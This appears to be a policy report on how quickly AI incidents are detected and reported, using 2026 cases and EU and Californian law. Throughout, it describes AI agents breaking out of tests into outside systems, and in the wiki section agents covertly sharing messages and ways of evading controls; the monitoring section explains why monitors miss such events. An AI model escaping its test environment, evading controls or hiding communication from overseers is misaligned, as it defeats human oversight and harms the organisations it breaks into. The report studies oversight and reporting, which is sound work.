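Some critics argue that rules of this kind won't work for AI that keeps learning. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, points out that the AI Act and SB 53 select models for regulation by the computing power used to train them, which becomes a worse guide to capability if a model goes on learning from its users. A pre-release audit also becomes less reliable as such a model changes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, goes further, arguing that the moment between training and deployment will stop being meaningful. He concludes that it would be a mistake to set fixed safety rules now.

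Current rules recognise that an AI product can change after release, so the claim that they assume a fixed product is not literally true. Measure 7.6 expressly mentions further training, new tools and more computation. Article 43(4) exists because the EU's legislators expected some systems to keep learning, and SB 53 counts training that happens after the original run. Goemans and colleagues worry about gains from scaffolds and extra computation, but they too want to supplement rules about models rather than replace them.

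A narrower version of the criticism holds up. The strictest duties apply when a developer decides to release something, and the looser ones depend on the developer noticing a change. A model that learns in use can change without a release decision, and the change may happen where the developer isn't monitoring. The criticism is stronger against SB 53 than against the Code, because the Code requires signatories to keep monitoring after release and to act on what they find.

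Wilf-Townsend predicts that if models learn from individual users, there will be at least as many models as users, and that this could make model-based regulation unworkable. The prediction is about changes to weights, and developers don't yet appear to change the weights of the leading general-purpose models for each user. But assistants that keep a separate memory for each user already come close to what Wilf-Townsend describes, and no rule requires anyone to report how they have diverged until a developer notices a material change or somebody is harmed.

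## How long does it take to discover and report an incident in practice?

Developers whose AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 took from 11 days to at least two months to find out. They then took about a day to tell the victim in the fastest case, and at least 29 days in the slowest case with known dates. Reporting deadlines can shorten only the delay between discovery and notification.

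All of these incidents arose in testing or training. They show how long discovery and reporting take, not how deployed systems drift.

### Seven cases from 2026

| Incident | Start | Developer learned | Affected party learned | Authority learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 8 July | 19 July (first alert), 20 July (link to Hugging Face) | By 16 July (attack), 20 July (OpenAI's role) | EU: by 21 July, exact day unknown | 16 July (attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
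| OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki to exchange messages | May, day unknown | Weeks before 5 September, day unknown | Unknown | EU: by 7 September, day unknown and report disputed | 4 September |
| OpenAI agents used RubyGems, a software registry, for purposes that remain in dispute | May, day unknown | Unknown | Unknown | EU: aware by 18 September, day unknown, no formal report by then | 11 September |
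| An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August, exact day unknown | Email sent 10 September, read 11 September | Same email, since a government agency runs the portal | By 24 September |
| Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside firm's test | May, day unknown | By late July, day unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 18 September |
| Anthropic's Claude models broke into three organisations during tests | Unknown | By 30 July, day unknown | Unknown | EU: by 30 July, day unknown | 30 July |
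| A Meta model broke into outside systems during a test | Unknown | By late July, day unknown | Unknown | Unknown | July or August, day unknown |

### Hugging Face: 11 days to an alert

The Hugging Face case has the most complete dates. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the public internet on 8 July and compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI began to investigate after an internal alert on 19 July. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, told the company, and published the news on 21 July. Counting from 8 July, detection took 11 days if OpenAI became aware on the 19th, or 12 if it became aware on the 20th. The Code counts from awareness of the model's involvement in the incident, which suggests that the five-day limit started on 20 July and ended on 25 July.

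Hugging Face noticed the attack first. On 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had gone to law enforcement, but it didn't know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Neither company knew that the agent was OpenAI's until three days later.

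The EU's AI Office heard about the incidents quickly. Foo (2026), reporting for Reuters, quotes a European Commission official as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic both informed the Commission before their incidents became public. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and published on 21 July, so it probably told the Commission within about a day, well inside the Code's limit. This first contact may not have been the formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI filed a formal report but doesn't give the date.

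Analysts disagree about whether the AI Act required that report. Herbosch argues that it did, but Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. MLex (2026) finds it unclear how the exemption applies once a model escapes from a test.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Around 26 May, about six weeks before the incident began, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents' activity inside the research network. The on-call staff investigated but advised that the test could continue. OpenAI took the affected software offline in response to another alert on 5 July. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were on the public internet again the next day.

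None of these signs led to an incident report, and probably no deadline required one, because no serious harm had occurred. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes them as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". That judgement is made with hindsight, and an important alert can look routine when it arrives. Still, the June alert came 22 days before the one that started the main investigation. If OpenAI had become aware of the problem in June, it might have prevented the break-in.

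### The Medicare portal: a month between discovery and notice

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so OpenAI took at most 54 days to detect it.

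OpenAI then waited at least 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September in an inbox for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Agency staff first noticed it at 2:12 p.m. the next day, during a daily check. After the weekend, the agency's cybersecurity team confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday the 15th. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email.

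A notification window would have ended when OpenAI sent the email, so these later delays count as response time. They were short compared with the 83 days that had already passed since the break-in, but an urgent notice about a system still causing harm could have sat in the same inbox for a day and a half.

The case was public by 24 September, when *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) covered Anthony Albanese's complaint about the delay. OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). The EU rules accept an incomplete first report, so a company can report before it finishes investigating. A five-day limit like the Code's, counted from 12 August, would have brought the notice forward by 24 days. The Code itself wouldn't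 have had this effect, because it covers reports to EU authorities, not to Australian agencies.

### Two cases that outsiders found

OpenAI's agents used a German wiki for two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) dates the incident to May.

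Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective made the incident public on 4 September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that they had found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Hardly anyone had a reason to watch the wiki, though anyone watching would have seen that something was wrong.

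OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day and acknowledged not having disclosed it publicly. Its leadership had already known for weeks, according to Reuters reporting that The Next Web cites. A European Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report but would not say when. The date OpenAI became aware of the incident is also not public. Without both dates, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported the incident "without undue delay", as Article 55 requires.

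Sources disagree on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident at all. The Brussels Times quoted the spokesperson about the report on 7 September, but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The first account is more likely to be right, since two outlets attribute it to a named official.

In the similar RubyGems case, independent researchers alleged on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May, including by trying to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the more serious allegation. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case but had received no formal report. If OpenAI's account is correct, it may have had nothing to report. Even so, such activity can go without public scrutiny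 for more than 14 weeks, as it did here between May and September.

### Tests run by an outside firm

Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all used an outside firm, Irregular, to test their models' security skills. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all four in late July that their models had broken into real systems during its tests. The companies then disclosed the break-ins separately, and Google was last.

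TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* dates Gemini's break-ins to May. If Google first learned of them from Irregular, it found out between seven weeks and three months after they happened. The date Irregular noticed them is unknown. The Code's deadlines start when the signatory itself becomes aware of an incident, so time during which only a contractor knew probably wouldn't count against the developer.

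Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, US time (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*), nearly two months after Irregular's notice. Fischer and Presta report that Google spoke publicly only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. Google may have told regulators or the three companies earlier, but the dates of any such notices are missing.

Anthropic moved faster once it started looking. After OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 old test runs and disclosed three incidents on 30 July, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026). It had also told the European Commission by then. The review and Irregular's notice came at about the same time, so it is unclear which first alerted Anthropic. Records of the break-ins already existed, but nobody had recognised what was in them.

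These cases are a biased sample. Undiscovered incidents have no detection lag to measure, so the known cases probably understate how long discovery takes. The sample can also overstate delays, because journalists and politicians pay more attention to late disclosures than to prompt ones. Seven cases, most with several dates missing, are too few for a reliable average.

### Why discovery takes so long

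One reason is the number of runs to monitor. Küsters points out that detecting a problem in a single run is different from raising a useful alarm across millions of them. Suppose there is one break-in among a billion runs, and a monitor catches every break-in but wrongly flags one harmless run in 10,000. It would raise about 100,000 false alarms. Staff who checked 500 alarms a day would need about 200 days to check them all, and the real break-in could be anywhere in the queue. Ranking the alarms by severity would help if the monitor can identify the severe ones.

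The evidence is also scattered among people who don't know that they should compare it. In the Hugging Face case, one team at OpenAI had seen odd behaviour in May, the staff on call had seen an alert in June, and the victim had the clearest evidence. A victim can usually tell that someone has broken in, but may not be able to identify the AI developer from logs of the attack. The developer may have a record of the agent's actions but not know that one of the systems the agent touched belonged to an outsider who had noticed damage.

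Developers also design tests and monitors mostly to catch failures they have already imagined. Writing for OpenAI in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) says that some failures arise only under the full range of real use, however extensive the testing before release. Sheahan proposes having reasoning models study how users respond, to find and diagnose cases where a model has done something wrong. This could shorten detection lag in a deployed product, where users see the results, but it would do less for an agent in an overnight test that no user is watching.

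Some of the delay is avoidable. OpenAI and Anthropic found old incidents by searching stored records, which they could have done earlier. Anthropic's review took at most nine days, if it began after OpenAI's announcement. A developer could limit the delay by running such a review every week, but only for the kinds of incident the review can detect, and it would have to pay for computation and staff.

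### Why slow drift may be harder to notice

Gradual drift in a deployed system has no single moment of failure, unlike a break-in, which happens at a particular time and usually has a victim who may complain. If a coding assistant becomes slightly more willing to write attack code each day, its behaviour looks much the same from one day to the next. Even afterwards, investigators might disagree about when the problem began.

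Ordinary random variation can hide a small decline. Suppose the assistant refuses 95% of harmful requests at release, and its developer gives it $n$ such requests every day. The developer compares the original refusal rate, $p_0$, with the current rate, $p_1$. By the usual statistical standard, a difference between the two is too large to put down to chance when it exceeds

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}+\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}.$$

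With 240 requests, the number Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used, this comes to about 4.7 percentage points. If the refusal rate fell by half a point a day, the decline would typically be detectable after about 10 days. At a tenth of a point a day, detection would take nearly seven weeks. These figures assume a fresh sample of requests each time. Reusing the same requests would make the test somewhat more sensitive.

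More testing shortens the wait. With 2,400 requests a day, the threshold falls to about 1.3 points, so the faster decline would stand out after three days and the slower one after two weeks. A developer can therefore catch slow drift reasonably quickly if it knows which behaviour to measure and keeps comparing results with the original version.

A change that nobody thought to measure is harder to detect, because monitors tuned to the system at release may miss it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a related example, though it involves a new model rather than drift. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, the company found new kinds of failure that its existing pre-deployment tests had missed, and it paused access. People were watching this new model closely and expecting surprises, but a product that has behaved well for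 months gets less of that attention.

When a change annoys users, they can be the fastest to detect it. OpenAI took only about three days to recognise GPT-4o's excessive flattery, but that change had reached everyone within two days, so it was easy to notice. If the same change had been spread over three months, many users might have got used to it. Few users would complain if a model began refusing fewer requests, whether the change was sudden or gradual.

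Searching old records also works less well for drift. A reviewer can recognise a break-in from one log, because an agent either entered a server without permission or didn't. But one answer to a dubious request is very little evidence of a trend, so the reviewer needs comparable answers from several dates, or snapshots of earlier versions to retest. If each customer's assistant has its own memory store, the reviewer needs these for every customer.

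None of the seven cases involved slow drift in a product, so how long drift takes to detect remains unmeasured. In the Medicare incident, a company with a dedicated security team took up to 54 days to find a discrete event in its own records. A gradual change spread over thousands of customers' systems could plausibly take longer to find.

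## How much can a system change before a report arrives?

If a developer retrains a coding model every five hours, takes 11 days to notice an incident and takes another five to report it, the model could go through about 77 updates between the start of the incident and the first report. Most of those versions would probably differ very little from one another. A product that changes only through named releases might stay the same for all 16 days, or it might change once, by more than the 77 small updates combined.

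### Counting the updates

The number of updates before the first protective step is the sum of the detection lag, the reporting time and the response time, divided by the update interval:

$$k = \frac{D + N + R}{U}.$$

Leaving out the response time, $R$, gives the number of updates by the time the report arrives. The first six rows of the table assume that the developer notices the incident immediately and uses the whole notification window. The last two rows add a detection lag.

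| Time until the report arrives | Weights retrained every 5 hours | Memory store, 20 sessions a day (assumed) | New version every 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 5 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 2 days | 10 | 40 | 0.1 |
| 72 hours | 14 | 60 | 0.1 |
| 5 days | 24 | 100 | 0.2 |
| 10 days | 48 | 200 | 0.5 |
| 15 days | 72 | 300 | 0.7 |
| 16 days (11 to detect, 5 to report) | 77 | 320 | 0.8 |
| 75 days (60 to detect, 15 to report) | 360 | 1,500 | 3.6 |

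Cursor reports updating its coding agent as often as every five hours, while two of OpenAI's everyday chat models came out three weeks apart. In the last column, a number below one is the chance that a release falls within the period. An official who receives a report on a leading general-purpose model after 15 days therefore has a fair chance of reading about the version still in use.

Updates can take less than five hours. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a smaller Cursor model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of it and collect the data for the next training step. At two hours per update, the 16-day case would allow 192 updates.

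The figure of 77 updates combines data from two companies. The 11-day detection lag comes from the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal tests at OpenAI rather than in a product that learns from its users. The count would also reach 77 only if the developer kept updating the system after discovering the problem. If it froze the system on day 11, the count would stop at 53. If it kept updating and an authority then took the seven days that Article 73 allows for high-risk systems, the count would reach 110.

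Updates made before anyone notices a fault can also reinforce it. In the months before the break-in, OpenAI's agents improvised a message board inside the company's research network and found a way onto the internet. OpenAI trained some of its research agents during that period, and on 8 July those agents worked out a new way to leave each other messages. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that they learned the habit in training.

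### Memory stores and scaffold releases

The figure of 20 sessions a day is an assumption about one firm's coding assistant, with each session saving one note. Every number in that column would double for a firm that used the assistant twice as much.

At 20 sessions a day, the firm would need about 18 days to match the 357 practice attempts that raised an agent's AppWorld score by 17 percentage points. That is close to the 16 days in the table. In Shao and colleagues' customer-service simulation, the agent picked up its bad refund habit between conversations 50 and 60, which the firm would reach on the third day. If 300 such firms shared one store, they would together reach 60 sessions in about 15 minutes.

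The German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over is one example of how fast agents can change a shared set of notes. According to TechSpot, researchers catalogued 14,666 edits between 11 May and 2 July, or about 280 a day. At that rate, agents would make more than 4,400 edits in 16 days. They used the wiki to share answers and ways of evading controls, so it was more like a memory store than an ordinary website. But thousands of agent names appear in the data, and a single customer's assistant would write far less.

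The assistant may learn little from many of the notes in its growing store. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers a test of whether AI systems get better at a complex board game by playing it. The results suggested that they struggle to learn from experience.

The table has no column for scaffold releases because a release counts as one step in every row. If a new tool causes an incident, the whole change has usually happened before the incident starts, so a shorter deadline doesn't reduce it. The deadline affects only how long customers use the new scaffold before the authority receives a report.

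### When the deadline makes a difference

Cutting a 15-day window to 72 hours brings a report forward by 12 days if the developer would otherwise have used the full 15. At one update every five hours, the system receives about 58 fewer updates before the report arrives, regardless of how long detection takes. The proportional reduction in total delay is $12/(D+15)$, where $D$ is the detection time in days, so it shrinks as detection takes longer.

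| Detection lag | Report arrives with a 15-day window | Report arrives with a 72-hour window | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Day 18 | Day 6 | 67% |
| 11 days | Day 26 | Day 14 | 46% |
| 60 days | Day 75 | Day 63 | 16% |

OpenAI took about three days to recognise GPT-4o's flattery. Sixty days is slightly longer than the 54-day maximum in the Medicare case, but some incidents stay hidden for longer than that. Outside researchers found the wiki activity only in late August, about 15 weeks after it began, though OpenAI may have learned of it earlier.

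With a 60-day detection lag, the model goes through 288 updates before the notification window opens. The window then adds at most 72 updates, or 14 under the shorter rule. A seven-day response time would reduce the percentage saving from the shorter rule slightly further, to 36% for the 11-day lag and 15% for the 60-day lag.

A shorter deadline also saves no time when the developer reports early. OpenAI's quick notice to the European Commission in the Hugging Face case would have arrived at the same time under a 72-hour, five-day or 15-day deadline.

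### Why 77 updates may amount to very little

Successive versions of a model can be almost identical. Fireworks AI, which sells AI training and hosting, compared successive saved versions of a model during reinforcement learning. A full copy took up 1,024 gibibytes, and the difference between versions averaged 20.3 gibibytes, or about 2%. Most weights changed so little that their rounded, stored values stayed the same.

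This measures file size, not behaviour. The experiments in which 10 malicious examples compromised a model's safety training show that a small change in the weights can matter a lot. Still, a change this small makes it unlikely that every five-hour update brings a noticeable new skill. Jackson and colleagues also describe Cursor's training signal as noisy and say that seeing progress takes large batches of data, so some differences between versions are probably due to chance.

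Even a clear improvement may not be a gain in capability. Cursor's edit-predicting model learned from a reward that, in simplified form, gave 0.75 points for a suggestion the user accepted and took away 0.25 for one the user rejected. Showing nothing scored zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion has an expected reward of

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by staying silent whenever $p$ is below 25%. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher than before. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01. For the same amount of programming, users therefore accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total. The model had mostly learned when to keep quiet, which is a change in propensity.

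Updates can also cancel each other out. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) compares two ways of teaching a model a series of tasks. One keeps training the same small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, while the other changes a memory table built into the model. It tracks "generic drift", which is roughly how far the model's internal processing of unrelated inputs has moved from its starting point. Drift on maths inputs rose almost steadily from 45% to 97% with the adapter, but with the table it reached 25% after the first task and stayed there because later changes largely cancelled out.

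Two products with the same number of updates could therefore end up very different distances from the versions that evaluators tested. A developer also cannot count on changes cancelling out if someone is pushing the model in one direction, as in Goemans and colleagues' example of malicious users who poison the data that a model learns from.

### If every update added a little

Suppose each update multiplies some measure of capability by $1+g$. After $k$ updates, the measure has grown by a factor of

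$$(1+g)^k.$$

Nobody has published a value of $g$ for dangerous capabilities in a deployed model. The table uses two assumed values, 0.1% and 1%, with one update every five hours.

| Time until the report arrives | Updates | Growth factor if $g$ = 0.1% | Growth factor if $g$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 5 | 1.005 | 1.05 |
| 5 days | 24 | 1.02 | 1.27 |
| 15 days | 72 | 1.07 | 2.05 |
| 16 days | 77 | 1.08 | 2.15 |
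| 75 days | 360 | 1.43 | 36 |

In the 16-day case, the system has become 8% more capable by the time the official reads the report with the lower value of $g$, and more than twice as capable with the higher value. The choice of $g$ affects this result far more than the choice between a five-day and a 15-day deadline.

The higher value can't last. A success rate that starts at 20% can't become 36 times as high, and a gain of 1% every five hours for a year would multiply the measure by about 37 million. Real gains level off as a model has less left to learn from its training data.

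Even 0.1% per update may overestimate the gain in ordinary usefulness. Cursor's 2.28% rise in lasting edits works out to an average of 0.07% per update if it took a week of updates at the fastest pace, or about 0.02% if it took a month.

A scaffold release can improve a system as much in one day as a long series of retraining updates. The self-improving agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* started from a very basic scaffold and raised its success rate by a factor of 2.5. At Cursor's pace, retraining would take about 19 days to match that gain if each update improved the success rate by 1% (92 updates), or about 191 days if each improved it by 0.1% (917 updates).

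### What a developer would have to measure

To replace the assumed values of $g$, a developer would need to run the same tests of dangerous capability on successive versions. Testing each update separately would hardly work, because the changes are too small to measure easily. If a model solves half the tasks in a test, a 0.1% improvement raises its success rate from 50% to 50.05%. By the usual statistical standard, telling those rates apart takes about 7.7 million tasks per version. After 77 such updates, the rate would be 54%, and about 1,200 tasks per version would be enough to distinguish it from the original 50%. Giving both versions the same tasks would reduce these numbers, but the developer would still learn more by comparing versions two weeks apart than by testing every release.

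The average would also need to be broken down, because it can hide new failures. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updates to self-driving software, starts from two questions a company faces before each release: does the update beat the version in service, and which situations does it fail that the old version handled? Suppose the old version passes 80 of 100 tests and the new one passes 82. The new version may have gained two passes and lost none, or gained 12 and lost 10. In the second case, the 10 new failures matter more for incident reporting than the net gain of two.

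*ContinualDrive* also lists the reference version as one of four measurement choices that can determine whether an update seems to have helped. The paper simulates updates from existing driving logs, without data from cars in service, but the same choice arises with a coding assistant. To measure how much a product has changed by the time a report arrives, its developer should compare the current version with the one running when the incident began.

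### A yardstick from new releases

Epoch AI reports that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that average rate, the best score rises by about 0.6 points in 15 days and by less than 0.01 points in five hours. Epoch's 90% uncertainty range for a single leading model is often about six points wide, so a gain of 0.6 points is far too small to detect.

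Capability rises in jumps. Epoch lists 13 record-setting models between September 2024 and June 2026, all at least 16 days apart. A 15-day window could therefore contain at most one record, and most contained none. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which came seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 3.2 points higher, an increase that would take 82 days at the average rate. A company that switched its coding assistant from GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro got the whole increase at once.

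The record compares different models, often from different companies, so Epoch's scores for successive versions of a model under one name are more relevant to change after release.

| Model | Versions compared | Days apart | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May and November 2024 | 191 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 and March 2025 | 88 | +4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March and May 2025 | 36 | −1.6 |
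| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May and June 2025 | 30 | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April and August 2026 | 111 | +5.9 |

The two Gemini changes are small enough to be noise, since the May and June scores both fall within the uncertainty range for March. The change in DeepSeek V4 Pro is too large to be noise, because the ranges for its two versions don't overlap. It averages 0.8 points per 15 days over 111 days, but anyone using the hosted model would have gotten the whole change on the day they moved to the new version. An incident report filed that week could describe a system almost six points weaker than the one customers were using.

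Six points on the index are hard to translate into what a system can do in practice. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A general index is also a poor guide to particular dangers, and it isn't designed to track how a system tends to behave.

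## What can a report still prevent once it arrives?

An incident report can still help end a continuing fault, protect other users of the same product, warn other developers and improve later versions, though it arrives too late to prevent the harm it describes. Those benefits depend on what people do after reading it, and public authorities have been slow so far. The European Commission had heard about the Hugging Face break-in by 21 July 2026. By early December it had sent OpenAI questions but had not announced any order to change or restrict anything.

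### What can authorities do, and how soon?

National authorities in the EU will have the tightest deadline. Article 73(8) of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires a market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report on a high-risk system. According to Latham & Watkins, these measures can include recalls, withdrawals from the market and bans on sale. EU product law also lets these authorities buy a sample under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it. But if the product is a cloud service, a new subscription gives them the current version, which may not be the one in the report.

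Seven days gives an authority little time to act when the first report may be incomplete. An authority that knows only that a recruitment system has been rejecting candidates by ethnicity could order the provider to suspend it and look for the cause afterwards. It can also ask questions, which the Commission's draft guidance expects providers to answer within 24 hours, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). The authority must tell the Commission about every serious incident immediately, even if it has taken no action.

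None of this has had a real trial yet, because no system will be legally high-risk before December 2027.

For general-purpose models, the Commission itself is the enforcer, and has been since 2 August 2026. It has four main powers:

- It can request documents and information. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets it set the deadline for each request, which must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
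- It can evaluate a model if those answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states have their representatives.
- It can ask the developer to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*.
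- It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web points out that this covers refusing corrective measures as well as breaking the underlying rules.

These articles set no deadline for the Commission to use any of the powers. Nor does a report oblige it to do so.

The European Commission can act quickly. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the AI Act, and the Commission must have made an initial finding that the developer broke the Act. The second condition could prevent the Commission from acting when a model causes serious harm even though its developer followed every rule. A fine takes longer,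 because the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

The regulation came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It suits changing systems better than one might expect, because the Commission can demand access to a model's weights and the machines that host it, and inspect and modify the system's state while using it. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

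The AI Office needs staff to use these powers. It had more than 140 in mid-2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people. In May, five members of the European Parliament warned that the Office's resources didn't appear to match its tasks. The Office had also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos, although developers have had to comply with such requests since August. A developer that retrains its model every five hours produces about 34 versions a week, too many for a team of this size to study individually.

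California's Office of Emergency Services has much less power. The reporting section published by Counsel Stack doesn't authorize it to stop or restrict a model. The office must review developers' reports, and it or the Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. An agency that receives a report could still use its own powers, and police who receive a warning under the 24-hour deadline can protect people in immediate danger.

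From 1 January 2027, the office must also produce a yearly summary with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. If the office reviews an incident just after finishing one summary, the next summary will be almost a year away.

### How the EU followed up the 2026 break-ins

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their break-ins in July, before it had any enforcement powers, and then voluntarily handed over documents. According to Euronews reporting cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information.

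The first requests had gone out by 9 October, when the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, described them to the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the AI Act. The requests focused more on preventing another incident than on repairing the last one. They covered outside evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether developers test models in environments the models can't break out of.

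In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any EU-based organisations, a basic fact still missing more than four months after the first notice.

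By 4 December, 136 days had passed since OpenAI's announcement, enough time for a model retrained every five hours to go through about 650 versions. OpenAI's products changed in bigger steps, such as the release of GPT-6 Astra in September.

The delay is a poor guide to how fast the Commission would act in an emergency. The Commission had no enforcement powers for the first 12 days, and the break-in was already over. OpenAI also said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released, so the Commission couldn't have protected anyone by withdrawing it from the market.

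It isn't clear that the Commission has power over such tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites Euronews reporting in which Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes a test and affects the EU market. If Scannell is right, promptly reporting a break-in during a test would give the Commission information but no way to compel a change.

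Bot Mutiny also cites an Axios report that on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, demanded documents on safety incidents from both companies.

### Which harms can a report avert?

The answer depends on the kind of harm, and for most kinds someone has to act well before any legal deadline.

| Harm | Can a report avert it? | Who must act | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
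| Harm already done | No, but it can help people recover | Developer and victim | As soon as either knows |
| Harm nobody can recall, such as the theft of weights | Only some of the later misuse | Developer's security staff, then likely targets | Before the copying ends, perhaps within minutes |
| Continuing harm from the same system | Yes, if the developer hasn't already stopped it | Developer, then the authority | Within hours; seven days for an authority under Article 73 |
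| Repetition for other users | Yes | Developer and its customers | Before another user meets the same conditions |
| The same failure at another developer | Yes, if somebody passes on a warning | Authority or first developer, then the other developer | Before the other system fails; no legal deadline |
| Failures in later versions | Yes | Developer, with pressure from the authority | Before the next release or training cycle |

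When a coding assistant deletes a firm's records, the developer should tell the firm directly and quickly so that it can restore a backup. A report to a regulator won't recover the records, but it adds accountability and documents what happened.

Theft of a model's weights is worse because nobody can undo it. The full copy that Fireworks AI measured took up 1,024 gibibytes. A thief could copy it in about 15 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, or in about a day at 100 megabits per second to avoid attention. Most such thefts would therefore be complete before even a 24-hour reporting deadline ran out. The developer can't roll back the thief's copy or add a filter to it. But a warning could still give likely targets time to prepare, for example by fixing security holes that the stolen model is good at finding.

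Speed matters most when harm is continuing, and the developer is nearly always better placed to act than an official because it can switch off a tool within minutes. An authority becomes important if the developer won't act, perhaps because it disputes the cause or because the faulty feature is profitable. But a developer that denies there is a problem may not file a report either. In high-risk cases under the draft guidance, a customer who can't get an answer from the provider would have to report instead.

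A fault can also harm other users of the same product while the developer investigates. Suppose 300 firms each run 20 sessions a day with a coding assistant, and a fault causes serious harm once in every 10,000 sessions. That is 0.6 harmful sessions a day. If the developer left the fault in place until it reported, it should expect about three more harmful sessions under a five-day deadline and nine under a 15-day deadline. If it switched off the faulty part as soon as it learned of the fault, there would be almost none under either deadline.

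A central fix doesn't always reach every customer. If the cause is a bad note in a memory store, the developer may have to search every customer's store for it. If customers run downloaded copies of a model, the developer can't roll those copies back and can only warn the customers.

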